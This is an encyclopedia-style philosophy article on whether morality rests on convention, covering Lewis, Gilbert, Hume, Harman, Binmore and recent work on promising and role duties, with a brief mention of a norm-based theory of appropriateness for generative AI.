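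A latecomer who fights a possessor makes a mistake, since he loses 1 he could have kept. Many people would say that he also wrongs the possessor, but the payoffs do not explain why. Philosophers describe this reaction using the notion of a social norm, a standard that members of a group generally accept for one another's behaviour and are disposed to enforce.

Lewis thought that every convention becomes a norm of this kind. Someone who breaks a convention goes against other people's preferences and usually his own, so others will think badly of him and reproach him. Verbeek, who is sympathetic to Lewis, thinks this is an exaggeration. By convention, people mark a bottle of poison with a skull and crossbones, but nobody is likely to reproach someone who writes POISON on it in large bright letters.

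Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, argue that a convention need not involve any norm. They imagine some friends who meet for lunch every Friday at noon at Imelda's Inn. Another place or time would have done as well, but each goes there because the others do. The friends hate social obligations. If any of them felt that they had to turn up, or believed the others thought so, the lunches would lose their charm and end. The arrangement meets Lewis's conditions, yet it can exist only while nobody treats it as a requirement.

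*Convention for One* argues that even one person can have a convention. Kate takes a pill during the night and tips the bottle over so that she will know in the morning that she has taken it. She could just as well have used an upright bottle as the signal. Her system solves a coordination problem between Kate at night and Kate in the morning, but nobody has grounds for complaint if she changes it.

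Margaret Gilbert would not count most cases of this sort as conventions. She defines a social convention as a "group fiat", a principle of action that a group has jointly accepted. People jointly accept a principle when they have openly shown that they are willing to support it, and all of them know this. They are then committed together, and each can hold the others responsible for following it. In Gilbert's example, a circle of friends has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, but hardly any of them still do. On her account the convention still exists, because they still accept that they ought to send the notes.

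Lewis's answer to cases like this is that if people in an office talk of a convention to number pages in the upper right, but nobody does it, they are expressing a hope or trying to encourage the others, much as followers of a pretender to the throne call him king. This explanation is plausible for the office, but less so for the thank-you notes if people feel guilty about not writing them. Gilbert later accepted that her account and Lewis's are compatible, since they may describe different things that both help create social order.

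Andrei Marmor agrees with Lewis that conventions are arbitrary but denies that they must solve coordination problems. His main example is chess. Its rules define what chess is and what counts as playing it correctly, so Marmor calls them constitutive conventions. Unlike the rule of the road, which helps drivers, they do not help people who already want to coordinate their moves. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Social Conventions*, a review of his 2009 book, Marmor thinks that there are always further reasons for following a convention, which depend partly on other people following it. Someone might play chess for the competition, but this gives her a reason to move her bishop diagonally only because other players do. In *On convention*, Marmor (1996) objects that Gilbert's appeal to joint acceptance does not distinguish conventions from many other rules or explain what reason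 anyone has to follow conventions.

Southwood and Eriksson distinguish conventions from norms. Conventions are regularities of behaviour that people want to follow as long as others do, and they mainly serve to make coordination easier. Norms are principles that people accept as requirements, and they mainly serve to make people accountable to one another. A norm can exist even when most people break it. In the imaginary Moldova that Southwood and Eriksson describe, most people secretly urinate in public swimming pools, but they believe that one must not and would be shocked to catch anyone doing it. A norm can also exist when nobody wants to comply with it. All Australians might secretly long to go naked on the beach and still think that nobody may.

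### Queueing, table manners and murder

Queueing fits Lewis's account fairly well. *Limited Conventions about Morals* (Ferreira 2017) compares most shops with busy bars. In a shop, standing in line gets a customer served because the staff and the other customers expect it. In a bar where people go straight to the counter and try to catch the bartender's eye, someone who waits in line may never get a drink. The best action depends on what the others do, and either system can work. However, everyone in a queue would like to be nearer the front, so the case also resembles the contest over a resource. It therefore needs the looser definition that Verbeek or Sugden offers.

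That definition still does not explain why people waiting at a bus stop think they are entitled to send a man who pushes in to the back, rather than merely finding him surprising or inconvenient. Gilbert would explain this by their joint acceptance of the queue, and Southwood and Eriksson by a norm that has developed around the convention. An advantage of the second explanation is that it also allows for people who line up simply because it works, and who would not mind if someone went ahead of them.

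Lewis treats table manners as conventional. People eat soup with a spoon out of habit, but he thinks the habit lasts because they expect others to use spoons and prefer to eat as others do. If he came to expect people to pour soup into their mouths through funnels, he would soon notice that there was an alternative to the spoon. This assumes that diners care about eating alike. Wayne Davis objects that fashions in clothing do not solve coordination problems, since people do not usually care how others dress, and one could make the same objection about spoons.

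Marmor's notion of a constitutive convention may suit formal manners better. Oxford dons pass the port to the left, which is arguably part of dining in that style, much as moving the bishop diagonally is part of playing chess. Southwood and Eriksson use the same custom as an example of a social norm. A don thinks that he must pass the port to the left partly because he believes that dons generally do. The norm could persist for a while after the practice had lapsed if dons had not noticed the change.

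The ban on murder fits Lewis's conditions badly. Most people would refuse to murder even if murder were common, so they don't refuse in order to fit in. In a place where everyone attacked first, it might be safer to do the same, but the fifth condition would still not be met, because nobody there would want one more attacker. However, as Verbeek points out, societies have differed over details of the ban, such as who counts as innocent and whether rulers may kill, and they could also differ over voluntary euthanasia. Conventions may therefore settle some of the boundaries of murder without being the reason murder is wrong.

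Marmor's account gives a similar result, because it requires a convention to have an alternative that would serve the same reasons, and it is hard to think of such an alternative that permits murder. Gilbert's definition seems to count the ban on murder as a convention, since a group could jointly accept that its members must not kill one another. This supports Marmor's complaint that her definition covers too much, at least if conventions are meant to contrast with rules that no group could sensibly do without.

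Southwood and Eriksson would call the ban a norm, but a moral one. Canadians accept that people must not murder their parents, but not because other Canadians refrain from it. The dons' reason for passing the port to the left, by contrast, is based on what dons do. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Southwood's later work uses this difference to separate moral judgments from conventional ones. On his account, a judgment is moral only if the grounds the person has in mind do not rest on a social practice. A practice may still help to determine what a moral principle requires, as the rule of the road does.

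This test depends on why people think a rule binds them, and they could be wrong. A conventionalist can compare the Canadians to the people in Burge's example, who spoke their language by convention even though they were sure it was the only possible one. To rule this out, a non-conventionalist has to show that the wrongness of murder is independent of convention, not just that people believe it is.

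## The case for grounding morality in convention

Murder is a hard case for conventionalists, but property is an easier one. A visitor who knows none of the local rules can see that one man is killing another, but can't tell who owns a field just by looking at it. Somebody owns the field only if there are rules about who may use it and who must keep out. David Hume built the classic argument for conventionalism on property, and Gilbert Harman and Ken Binmore later offered related accounts of morality as a whole.

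### Hume on justice and property

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that justice is an artificial virtue because people had to invent it. By justice he mainly means respect for other people's possessions. He considers kindness to one's own children a natural virtue because it needs no invention.

The argument begins with human weakness. A lion needs a lot of food but is strong enough to get it, while a sheep is weak but can live on grass. Human beings need food, clothes and shelter, but are badly equipped to get any of these alone. Living together makes them stronger, allows each to specialise in one kind of work, and lets them help one another through bad luck.

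Hume thinks that limited generosity and scarcity make it hard for people to live together. He doesn't think people are merely selfish, and points out that most men with families spend most of their money on their wives and children. But people care much more about relatives and friends than about strangers, so their interests clash. They clash mainly over possessions, because possessions can change hands without losing their value and there are never enough of them. Nobody can take another person's peace of mind, and Hume thinks a man who robs someone of bodily strength gains nothing for himself.

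Natural moral feelings do not solve this problem. If anything, they make partiality stronger, since people blame a man who puts a stranger before his own family. The solution is a convention. I notice that I would benefit from leaving your goods alone if you left mine alone, and you notice the same. Once we have made this clear to each other, we start to act on it, and we come to rely on the rule as we see what happens when people break it. We do not have to promise anything. Hume thinks promises themselves depend on a convention, and he gives the example of two men who row a boat in time without having promised to. Languages and money developed in the same way. People do not have to become less greedy either, because they can see that they will get more by restraining their greed than by fighting over everything.

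Hume holds that words such as "property", "right" and "obligation" have no meaning until this convention exists. If he is right, it would be circular to explain the rule against stealing by saying that people already had a right to their property.

Hume supports the argument by imagining what would happen if either limited generosity or scarcity disappeared. Nobody divides up the air, because there is enough for everyone, and affectionate couples don't care which of them owns what. If everything were as plentiful as air, or if people loved everyone as they love themselves, nobody would have thought of justice. In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume adds that religious enthusiasts had often tried to hold all goods in common, but people's selfishness made them return to separate property. He concludes that justice exists only because it is useful.

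Hume argues that justice would be useless if goods were not scarce. This shows that justice has a purpose, but not that it is a convention. Medicine would also be useless if nobody fell ill, but whether penicillin kills bacteria does not depend on convention. A non-conventionalist could say that people always have a duty to consider one another's needs, and that this duty requires rules of property only where goods are scarce. Hume's better argument is that scarcity does not settle who owns what. People might give a field to whoever farmed it first, to whoever has held it longest or to the last owner's children, so nobody can know whose field it is without knowing which rule the others follow.

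Hume also explains why people should respect property even when doing so has bad results. A good man who returns a fortune to a miser, or to a bigot who stirs up rebellion, acts justly, although the public would be better off if he kept it. Hume argues that the benefit comes from the whole system of property, which would not survive if people made an exception whenever one seemed useful. This explanation gives his account an advantage over theories that justify each act of honesty by the good it does.

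Hume also explains why people think it wrong to break the rules of property they have adopted. In a small group, anyone can see that theft threatens an arrangement they all need. In a large nation, a man may forget this when he is tempted to steal, though he still notices it when someone steals from him. He also dislikes thefts that do not affect him, because he shares the victims' distress through what Hume calls sympathy. People then apply the same judgment to themselves, partly because they pick up other people's disapproval. Parents and politicians encourage these feelings, but Hume denies that politicians could have created them from nothing, because words such as "honourable" would mean nothing to people who had no moral feelings to begin with.

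Hume is therefore a conventionalist about justice but not about all of morality. Convention determines what counts as theft, while sympathy, which is not a convention, leads people to disapprove of it. This makes his position more plausible, but it limits the support he offers for the view that every moral standard binds by convention.

Hume's account also offers little to people who have nothing to bargain with. In the *Enquiry* he imagines rational creatures so weak that they could never resist human beings or make them feel the effects of resentment. He says that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. *Hume and Vanderschraaf* discusses the work of Peter Vanderschraaf, who defines people as vulnerable if they cannot contribute by their own efforts to what a society gains from cooperation. He argues that a theory which denies such people any of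 the benefits of justice is not a proper account of justice, and that Hume's theory does this. Hume was also wrong to think that nobody profits from taking away another person's bodily powers, since slave owners profited from doing so. A Humean can condemn them for their inhumanity, but this appeals to a natural virtue rather than to the convention about property.

### The sensible knave

In the *Enquiry*, Hume considers a "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy but thinks the wisest man takes advantage of the exceptions. Suppose he can cheat an heir out of some money undetected. The system of property will survive, and he will be richer. He has good reason to want other people to obey the rules, but apparently none to obey them himself on this occasion. Antiphon raised the same problem in describing a man who follows the law only in front of witnesses. Repeated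 dealings explain why two farmers go on helping each other, but they do not solve the problem, because a farmer can punish his neighbour for cheating only if he finds out.

Hume gives two answers. The first is that knaves tend to overrate their cunning. They mean to cheat in moderation and in secret, but they give in to a large temptation and permanently lose their reputation. The second is that even a knave who is never found out gives up his peace of mind and the satisfaction of knowing he is honest, which are worth more than any luxuries he could buy. Hume admits that neither answer is likely to convince a man who feels no reluctance to act badly.

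The first answer is weak when the risk of discovery is tiny, as it sometimes is. The second works for most people, because most people feel bad about cheating. But a clever knave might decide that his guilt is only a habit his parents taught him, and try to get rid of it. Hume can still say that the knave acts wrongly, since other people would disapprove if they knew what he did, but he cannot give every knave a reason to care. Non-conventionalists have much the same difficulty, since a man who does not mind cheating is unlikely to change his ways on hearing that honesty would be a duty under any convention. The knave is a more serious problem for a conventionalist who thinks that rules bind people because following them is in their interest.

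### Harman on moral bargaining

In *Justice and Moral Bargaining*, Harman (1983) extends conventionalism to the parts of morality that Hume had left out. He holds that all of morality consists of conventions that people reach by continual tacit bargaining. He adapts Hume's example of two rowers by giving each a preferred pace. They keep adjusting to each other until they row at the same pace, usually somewhere between the two they prefer. Harman thinks that rich and poor, or strong and weak, adjust the principles they live by in the same way, so morality is a compromise that keeps changing.

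Harman had already defended a version of this view in his 1975 article "Moral Relativism Defended", also available in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). People have an agreement, in Harman's sense, when each intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. They need not remember agreeing or be able to state the principles, just as members of an orchestra can play together without being able to say exactly how they do it.

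Harman's definition of agreement helps him answer the old objection that an agreement cannot be the basis of morality unless people already have a duty to keep agreements. He answers that to agree, in his sense, is to intend to do one's part, and people who intend to do something are already motivated to do it. This doesn't cover someone who only pretends to agree to take advantage of the others, and Harman accepts that such a person may have no reason to be honest.

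In the article, Harman also analyses the word "ought" as relating four things: an agent *A*, an action *D*, some considerations *C* and some motivating attitudes *M*. "*A* ought to do *D*" then means roughly that, given *C* and given that *A* has attitudes *M*, *D* is the action that *A* has most reason to do. Harman suggests that these attitudes are intentions to keep an agreement. He imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting the gang and despising everyone else, and who is about to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say this man ought not to kill Ortcutt, because the man has no attitude that would give him a reason not to. We can still call him a criminal and say it is terrible that such killings happen.

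Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), replies that telling the killer he ought not to do the job would be pointless but not meaningless. It makes no sense to tell a car that it ought not to have run someone over. But the killer would understand being told that he ought to get on with the job, and if that makes sense, so should its denial. It could also be useful to tell someone else that the killer ought not to do it, such as a person wondering whether to keep his promise to his employers. This is a good reply, and Harman eventually gave up his claim about logic. In *Moral relativism is moral realism* (2015), he agrees that relativism is not best understood in this way. He compares moralities to languages instead, and still speculates that bargaining influences what they contain.

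### Why harming seems worse than failing to help

Harman's main evidence for the bargaining theory is a puzzle about harm and aid. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs and a sixth with healthy organs. Most people think the surgeon must not cut up the sixth patient to save the other five, even though surgeons have a duty to help as many patients as they can. They seem to believe that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Harman finds this mysterious if morality is based on sympathy, since there are five people to sympathise with if the surgeon does nothing and only one if he operates.

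Gilbert Harman thinks bargaining explains why the duty not to harm others is commonly taken to be stronger than the duty to help them. Everyone gains if people stop harming one another, so rich and poor, strong and weak can all accept a strong rule against harm. A strong rule of mutual aid would mainly benefit the poor and the weak, while the rich and the strong would do most of the helping. The rich and the strong would therefore resist it, and the likely compromise is a weaker rule of mutual aid.

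Suppose, for example, that whenever one person helps another, the helper loses 1 unit and the person helped gains 3, and that a rich man has to help nine times for every time he needs help. A rule that people must always help leaves him worse off by 6, because he gains 3 and loses 9. A poor man who receives help nine times and gives it once gains 27 and loses 1. But if people only have to help when they would lose very little, say 0.1, the rich man gains 3 and loses 0.9, so he has a reason to accept this weaker rule.

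Harman calls the theory a hypothesis that he cannot prove, and he stresses that he is explaining the difference between harm and aid, not defending it. But he thinks that other parts of morality support the theory too. Most people believe that everyone has a right to defend his own life, and utilitarians, who judge acts by how much they benefit everyone overall, have struggled to explain this. Harman, following Thomas Hobbes, points out that people know they would fight for their lives if they had to, whatever they had said beforehand. They therefore cannot sincerely intend to refrain from self-defence, so their agreement could not include a rule against it.

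Several objections concern whether people would make the bargain Harman describes. Lomasky thinks the rich would reject even a weak duty to help, because they would hardly ever need help themselves. Whether they would reject it depends on how often they would have to give help compared with how often they would need it. If the rich man in the example had to help ninety-nine times for every time he needed help, he would lose 9.9 under the weaker rule and gain only 3. In that case Harman would have to say that the poor can offer something else in return, such as not rebelling.

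Christopher New, whom Lomasky cites, notes that strength and wealth do not always go together. A strong but poor man has little to fear from a weak but rich neighbour and could easily take his money, so he would lose by accepting a rule against harm. Harman answered that the rich can afford armies. In a second article, *Relativism and Rights* (1980), Lomasky points out that the poor usually outnumber the rich, which is also a kind of strength. A better answer for Harman may be Hobbes's remark that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by trickery or with the help of others. If Hobbes is right, nearly everyone would gain from some rule against violence, though perhaps not from the same one.

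Lomasky's best objection uses Harman's own example of the surgeon. The rich and the poor are about equally likely to need a new organ, so if they bargained purely out of self-interest, they should find it easier to agree about organs than about money, and they might well agree to let surgeons take them. Suppose six people are each equally likely to be any one of the six patients. Each has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the surgeon may kill one to save five, but only a 1/6 chance if the surgeon may not. Harman could repeat his point about self-defence and say that nobody can sincerely agree to let a surgeon cut him up, but this would explain only why the sixth patient may resist, not why the surgeon must leave him alone. Harman could also say that people would stop going to hospital if surgeons had this power. That is a sensible reason for the rule, but it doesn't depend on a compromise between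 rich and poor.

Infants are a further difficulty, because they cannot bargain, yet people regard killing them as a serious harm. Harman explains people's objection to cruelty to animals by their wish to make their principles coherent, since it seems arbitrary to care about suffering in human beings and ignore it in animals. He could say the same about infants. But he also thinks the wish for coherence has only a weak influence, which he uses to explain why people treat animals in ways they would never treat one another. Most people's objection to infanticide is strong.

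Robert Coburn suggests another explanation of why harming people seems worse than failing to help them. Natural selection may have favoured people who are strongly disposed not to harm others and only weakly disposed to help. Lomasky replies that this is not a true alternative, because the genes might act by making people bargain as Harman describes. That is possible, but the genes might also make people feel a horror of attacking others that does not depend on any bargain. Coburn offers no direct evidence either way.

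Lomasky prefers an explanation in the tradition of John Locke, who thought that people have natural rights. On this view, each person has their own life to lead, and harming people is wrong because it interferes with this. Lomasky compares the rule against harm with a strong duty to help, under which people must help whenever the benefit is even slightly greater than the burden of helping. Both disrupt some people's plans, but people can avoid harming others by planning carefully, whereas they cannot plan so as never to meet someone who needs help. A strong duty to help might therefore require anyone to drop their own projects at any moment to serve somebody else's.

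This explains the surgeon's case better than bargaining does, because it does not depend on who is rich. However, it assumes that people have a right to direct their own lives, which Lomasky admits he has not shown. Lomasky gives a reason for treating harm as worse, while Harman describes how people might have come to treat it that way. Both could be right, since people might have bargained their way to a principle that was true anyway. In that case Harman would have explained how the principle arose, but not what grounds it.

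Lomasky also argues that if people learned that Harman was right, and that the duty to help is weak only because the rich refused to accept a stronger one, they would probably take its weakness less seriously. Harman objected that this assumes relativism is false. Lomasky replies that Harman was supposed to show that relativism best explains people's moral beliefs, so he cannot ignore the beliefs that do not fit. Harman can still say that people may reject a bad bargain by appealing to something else they have agreed on, such as a principle against taking advantage of the weak.

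Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva raise a more basic objection in their book *Relativism*. They argue that people could not negotiate about morality unless they already understood words such as "good" and "evil" and knew how to apply them, so morality cannot come entirely from agreement. Boghossian, though he is no relativist, rejects this argument in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention* (2022). He argues that people could establish a norm without words, by punishing violators and teaching children to resent them. Even if people did need the concept of wrongness to negotiate, they might need to know only that calling an act wrong is a way of criticising it, which would leave them free to decide which acts were wrong. Boghossian seems right that moral conventions are possible, but this does not show that our own moral standards are conventions.

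### Binmore on fairness

Harman does not explain in detail how people settle on one bargain rather than another. Binmore, an English economist, tries to explain this in *Natural Justice* (2005). He begins with the folk theorem from game theory. Roughly, the theorem is that a very wide range of arrangements can be equilibria when people expect to go on dealing with one another for long enough and can see what the others do. An arrangement only has to give each person more than he could secure if the others stopped cooperating with him.

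Many of these arrangements are unfair. In the example of Hume's two farmers, each gets 2 if both help and 1 if neither does, while a lone helper gets 0 and his neighbour gets 3. Suppose they settle into a pattern in which one farmer helps every year and the other helps only two years out of three. The first farmer gets an average of 4/3 a year and the second gets 7/3. If the first farmer refuses to accept this, the second can stop helping altogether, and the first will get only 1 a year. So the first farmer has a reason to accept the pattern as long as he expects it to last long enough.

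Binmore thinks that norms of fairness developed because groups needed a quick way of choosing between equilibria. A group that fought over every arrangement would do worse than one whose members could quickly agree on which was fair. He suspects that these norms began with sharing food. A hunter does not know whether he will catch anything tomorrow, so it makes sense for him to agree today that whoever catches something will share it. He is then choosing a rule without knowing whether he will be giving food or receiving it. John Rawls used a similar idea in his original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be. Rawls offered it as a way of working out what justice requires, but Binmore thinks that people already use something like it when they ask what is fair.

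Since no one outside society can enforce the agreement, Binmore requires a fair arrangement to be an equilibrium. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that if people did not know who they would be, they would choose the arrangement with the greatest total benefit, even if some of them did badly. Binmore replies that the losers would have no reason to stick to it and would ask to start again. He therefore expects a more equal result, in which people share the gains from cooperation in certain proportions.

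The proportions depend on how a society compares one person's gains with another's, and Binmore thinks culture determines that comparison. The method of finding a fair arrangement is then much the same everywhere, but societies may get different results from it. This gives conventionalists a good explanation of why people everywhere care about fairness but disagree about what is fair.

The theory is weaker as a justification of fairness. Binmore thinks that a society's way of comparing gains eventually adjusts to the balance of power, until people get roughly what they would have got by bargaining without any idea of fairness. The fairness norm makes a difference mainly when circumstances change, because people then apply their old standard to a new situation. Suppose that a society has long had the convention that group A takes whatever it and group B both want. Its members may have learned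 to give very little weight to group B's losses, and so think the convention fair. Binmore could explain why they think this, but he does not believe in any further standard by which they would be mistaken.

### The argument from variety

Many people come to conventionalism because they notice that moral rules vary between societies. The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict gave a well-known version of this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* counts her among the students of the anthropologist Franz Boas who put forward forms of relativism. In her article "Anthropology and the Abnormal" (1934), Benedict describes a chief of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific coast of North America, whose sister and niece went on a journey and never came back. They may have drowned or drunk bad whisky. The chief gathered a war party, which found seven men and two children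 asleep and killed them, and the warriors felt good about it. The Kwakiutl thought that any death in the family was an affront that had to be wiped out by another person's death. Benedict concluded from cases like this that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits".

This conclusion does not follow. People have also disagreed about whether the earth moves, and that does not make every answer right for those who accept it. Moral rules may differ because people live in different circumstances or have different beliefs about the facts, which may be why the Greeks and the Callatiae honoured the dead in different ways. The Kwakiutl killings are harder to explain this way. According to Benedict, it made no difference to the Kwakiutl whether an enemy or an illness had killed their relatives, so they were probably not just mistaken about who was to blame. This looks like a real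 difference in moral outlook, but the Kwakiutl could still have been wrong, and their victims would presumably have thought they were.

"Good" does not mean the same as "socially approved". A reformer who says her society approves of something bad may be mistaken, but she is not contradicting herself. Even if the same rules existed everywhere, they might still be conventions, just as driving on the left would still be a convention if every country did it.

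Moral variety is more useful as one piece of evidence for conventionalism among others. If people bargain their way to moral rules, as Harman thinks, we should expect groups with different resources and balances of power to end up with different rules. Non-conventionalists have to explain the same differences by circumstances, factual mistakes, self-interest or the difficulty of moral questions. They can probably explain many of them this way, and whether they can explain them all is partly a question for anthropologists.

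Some AI researchers have recently taken up the idea that norms vary and often have arbitrary content. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a norm as behaviour that a widely shared convention of approval and disapproval encourages. They think norms help people with different aims live together by preventing and settling conflicts. They want AI systems to follow the norms of each setting, so that an assistant for writing comedy would behave differently from one for teaching, and they worry that trying to align AI with a single set of values would let one group impose its values on others. In a 2025 follow-up, Leibo and several co-authors also question the assumption that rational people would eventually agree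 on one ethics under ideal conditions. The theory is mainly about what people treat as appropriate, and the 2024 paper accepts that norms can sustain bad behaviour. Calling such behaviour bad requires a standard that does not depend on a group's approval. The paper's claim that appropriateness often helps people flourish together might provide one, but then a norm would be good because of what it does for people, not because they have adopted it.

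## How conventions give rise to duties

Even if a rule is useful to nearly everyone, we need a further argument to show that a particular person has a duty to follow it. Juliet, who told Romeo that she would pick him up at five, may benefit from the practice of promising and still prefer to stay at home and watch a film. Philosophers often use promises to test whether conventions can create duties, because a promise seems to create a duty with just a few words.

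### The wrong-reason objection

In a 1990 article that Nieswandt quotes, Scanlon describes conventionalist explanations of such duties as having two stages. They start from a social practice, in which the members of a group mostly act alike, share some expectations and intentions, and treat some principles as standards for their conduct. They then add a moral judgment that, given these facts, a certain kind of behaviour is wrong. An anthropologist could establish that the practice exists, but the moral judgment needs a separate defence.

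Hobbes defended keeping promises by appealing to self-interest. People who break their promises risk being thrown out of the society that protects them, and they teach others to cheat, which weakens the practice. Rule-consequentialists, who judge acts by rules and rules by the good they do, appeal to everyone's interest instead. One of them, Brad Hooker, argues that trust would break down if people expected one another to break the usual rules whenever this seemed to do more good.

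Scanlon objects that explanations like these give the wrong reason why breaking a promise is wrong. If Juliet breaks her promise and leaves Romeo waiting on his doorstep until six, she has wronged him and owes him an apology. But if her act is wrong because it damages the practice of promising, she has wronged everyone who contributes to the practice and benefits from it, including millions of strangers and, oddly, herself. The objection relies only on the common belief that breaking a promise wrongs the person to whom it was made, not on any particular moral theory.

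Scanlon explains the duty to keep promises without appealing to a social practice of promising. He argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle requiring people to do what they have assured others they will do, and he regards a promise as an efficient way of giving that assurance. Margaret Gilbert and Stephen Darwall reply that this may explain why someone ought to keep a promise, but not why the person who received it is entitled to demand that they do. Melenovsky (2017), in *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity*, illustrates the difference with a man who promises a woman that he will take her to the shops. If he had instead promised her sister that he would take the woman, he would have to make the same trip, but he would wrong the sister by not making it. Scanlon could answer that the man has assured a different person in each case, but he would still have to explain why an assurance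 gives someone a right, and not just grounds for disappointment.

### Rawls and fair play

Rawls based the duty to keep promises on fairness. He held that people must do their part in an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. By making a promise, Juliet uses the practice for her own purposes, so it would be unfair of her to ignore its rules. This answers Hume's sensible knave better than Hobbes's account does, because cheating can be unfair even if nobody finds out. But on the usual reading of Rawls, if Juliet breaks her promise, she is unfair to everyone who keeps promises, so the wrong-reason objection applies to him too.

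Melenovsky tries to repair the theory by pointing out that people who take part in a practice contribute to it. They owe something for the benefits they get, but they also have a claim to the benefits that the rules provide. Some of these benefits are general, such as being able to make promises. Others are specific, such as being able to rely on Juliet to come at five, as she promised Romeo. Only Romeo has a claim to that, since only he can release her from the promise. A stranger who keeps his own promises can claim that Juliet should follow the rules of promising, but not that she should come to Romeo's door.

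This explains why Romeo's claim differs from the stranger's, but it makes his claim depend on his own contribution to the practice. A father who breaks a promise to his daughter seems to wrong her even if she is too young to have kept a promise herself, so Melenovsky would need another explanation for the daughter's claim.

### "Because you promised"

Nieswandt accepts the wrong-reason objection but denies that it refutes conventionalism. She thinks that the theories it refutes are not really conventionalist, and she shows this by comparing the reasons they give. Let *P* be a practice, *X* a person, *A* an action and *F* a fact, such as the fact that *X* has promised to do *A*. Then the two main positions are:

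- **Conventionalism:** if the rules of *P* require *X* to do *A* given *F*, and *P* is justified, then, given *F*, *X* must do *A* because of *F*.
- **Contractarianism and rule-consequentialism:** if the rules of *P* require *X* to do *A* given *F*, and *P* is justified, then, given *F*, *X* must do *A* because of whatever justifies *P*.

Both positions require a rule and a justified practice, and differ only in what comes after "because". Nieswandt puts Hobbes, David Gauthier and Binmore among the contractarians here, and treats Rawls separately. Applied to Juliet, the theories give these results:

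| Theory | Why Juliet must come | Whom she wrongs if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Conventionalism | She promised Romeo | Romeo |
| Hobbes and Gauthier | Keeping promises is good for her | Nobody, though she is imprudent |
| Rule-utilitarianism | Keeping promises does the most good overall | Everyone |
| Rawls, on the usual reading | Fairness requires her to follow just practices whose benefits she has accepted | Everyone who takes part in promising |

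Nieswandt uses football to argue that the reason for having a rule is not the reason for applying it. The game has an offside rule because it would be duller without one. But when the referee disallowed a goal by Abby Wambach against Colombia in June 2015, it was because she was offside, not because she had made the game dull. The moment was exciting, and she could have made the game much duller by standing still for ninety minutes, which the rules allow. In the same way, Juliet must come because she promised, even if people have the practice of promising because it helps them cooperate.

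Laura Valentini objects that the offside rule binds players because they have agreed to play football, and that drivers must stop at a red light for the same reason that justifies the rule, namely that stopping makes accidents less likely. Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, replies that an appeal to agreement still separates the player's reason from the reason for having the rule. Nieswandt adds that agreement could not explain promising, since people would then have to keep their promises because they had promised to do so. She also argues that Valentini's explanation of the traffic rule gives a driver no reason to stop when the road is empty. That is true, but some people will think that a driver who can see that the road is empty has no moral reason to stop.

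On Nieswandt's account, the rules of a practice also determine to whom someone owes a duty. If a man deliberately injures his neighbour, civil law treats this as a wrong to the neighbour, and criminal law as a wrong to the whole community. This lets her avoid the wrong-reason objection, but perhaps too easily. Suppose that in some society a broken promise to a married woman counts as a wrong to her husband. Most people would still think the woman is the victim. Nieswandt could reply that such a practice is unjustified, but then the rules alone do not determine who has been wronged.

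### How much conventionalism is left

Nieswandt justifies practices by people's need for them in order to live well, and she does not think that human needs are conventional. She points out that other conventionalists could appeal instead to the greatest good of the greatest number, or to the requirement to treat people as ends in themselves. Neither of those standards is conventional either. The purpose that justifies a practice may also justify particular rules within it. If elections exist to give voters control over the government, and large donations would take that control away, the rules should limit donations.

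Much still depends on convention, because human need alone does not settle what Juliet must do. But convention does not determine which practices have authority, so someone could accept Nieswandt's explanation of Juliet's duty and still be a non-conventionalist about the basic moral standards.

It is also unclear why Juliet must follow a rule just because people have good reason to keep the practice going. Nieswandt answers that this is what it means for a practice to be justified. Valentini objects that this principle looks designed to produce the conclusion, and Nieswandt replies that she means it to cover law, grammar and games as well as morality. Yet she also holds that the rules of football create duties only within the game, and that these have no moral weight. She distinguishes moral duties by the function their practices have in human life, so on her view human need makes Juliet's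 duty a moral one.

### Duties that come with a role

Juliet chose to make a promise, but people are often subject to rules they did not choose. In *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, Lovett (2025) gives three examples. Londoners queue for buses, and it is wrong to push in, but Romans do not queue and do nothing wrong by boarding as best they can. Diners in New York tip about 20 per cent, and it is wrong to leave much less, but in Tokyo nobody expects a tip. In China, older relatives press unmarried people in their thirties to find a spouse, whereas in England an aunt who did this would owe her nephew an apology. Lovett doubts that either family acts wrongly by its own country's norms.

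Family duties are also a main concern of Erin Taylor, in *All Together Now*. She tries to explain the duties people have as parents, friends, neighbours or citizens, and argues from three claims:

1. People need a society with social institutions in order to have many important goods, and institutions assign roles with rules attached.
2. A rule is "morally efficient" if following it does not violate overriding moral considerations in the typical case.
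3. Every conventional rule is presumed to create a pro tanto duty, which counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed, unless the rule is not morally efficient.

Taylor compares this to the law. If a society needs a legal system and has a reasonably just one, citizens have some duty to obey each of its laws, and nobody has to show that each law is necessary. Laws and other rules that are unjust enough have no authority. Slaves therefore don't have even a weak duty to obey their owners. Taylor judges rules separately from roles, so a guard at a slave-labour camp can have a conventional duty to call a medic when a prisoner falls ill, even though his job is evil.

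Taylor looks at typical cases because a convention can work only if ordinary people can tell when others are following it. She takes an example from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who described how the Azande of central Africa identified witches by giving poison to an animal and asking whether a suspect was guilty. If the animal died, the suspect had to make amends. This practice could settle disputes because everyone could see whether the animal had died, and nobody had to find out whether the suspect really was a witch. Conventions also cannot allow for secret motives or very strange circumstances. A good rule may therefore give the wrong result in an unusual case, which is why Taylor thinks conventional duties can be outweighed.

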